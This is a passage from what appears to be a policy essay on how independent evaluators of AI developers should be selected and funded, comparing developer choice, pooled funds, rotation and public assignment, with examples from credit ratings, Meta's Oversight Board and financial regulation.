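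Most of these laws and proposals still leave open who picks the evaluator. In Illinois the developer does. Letting companies choose who evaluates them has gone badly in other industries. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. Having plenty of clients did not protect the agencies' judgement, because a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and investors bought risky mortgage debt with excellent ratings.

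A pooled fund, like the one in the plan that Tech Policy Press published, is one remedy, but if membership is voluntary, a company can threaten to leave. Meta partly solved this problem for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people can post. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, so it couldn't take the money back after a decision it disliked. The board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A law can do better by making contributions compulsory, as the United States does for the body that inspects the auditors of public companies.

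A fund doesn't help much if the developer still chooses who gets access. METR, for example, takes no company money but could still lose its access after a harsh report.

Rotation deals with part of this. An evaluator that must leave after two years, whatever it writes, has less reason to please the company in the second year. Its successor may also find what it missed. But evaluators take a long time to learn how a developer's systems work, and much of that knowledge is lost when they leave. There are also so few qualified organisations that the same ones would soon return. And if the developer picks each successor, organisations hoping to be chosen have a reason to please it.

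Under public assignment, someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. Britain's financial regulator can already order a bank to undergo an outside review at the bank's expense, and can appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues want to combine public assignment with a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would collect the fees, and a committee with fixed terms would assign evaluators according to their expertise. If several qualified, the committee would use rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

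The details of the plan are good. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work and wouldn't earn more for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. An arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes about access, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result, so a company couldn't pass by withholding evidence. But most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, and companies wouldn't have to pay unless a legislature required it.

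Assignment also gives the assigner a lot of power. According to Eastland, Trump administration officials have been sceptical of the groups best suited to reviewing AI models because of the groups' perceived ideological leanings. A government like that could leave METR off the list and send in a weaker or more loyal evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues see the danger and suggest that the body in charge might need insulation from political changes. Publishing the selection criteria and letting rejected evaluators appeal would also help.

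Developers could try a small version of this without waiting for a law. Each signatory of the accord has agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December. One of them could ask a university or a standards institute to choose its auditor from a list of qualified organisations. The developer would publish the terms and promise to accept the choice for three years. It could still back out after a harsh report, but it would have to do so publicly.
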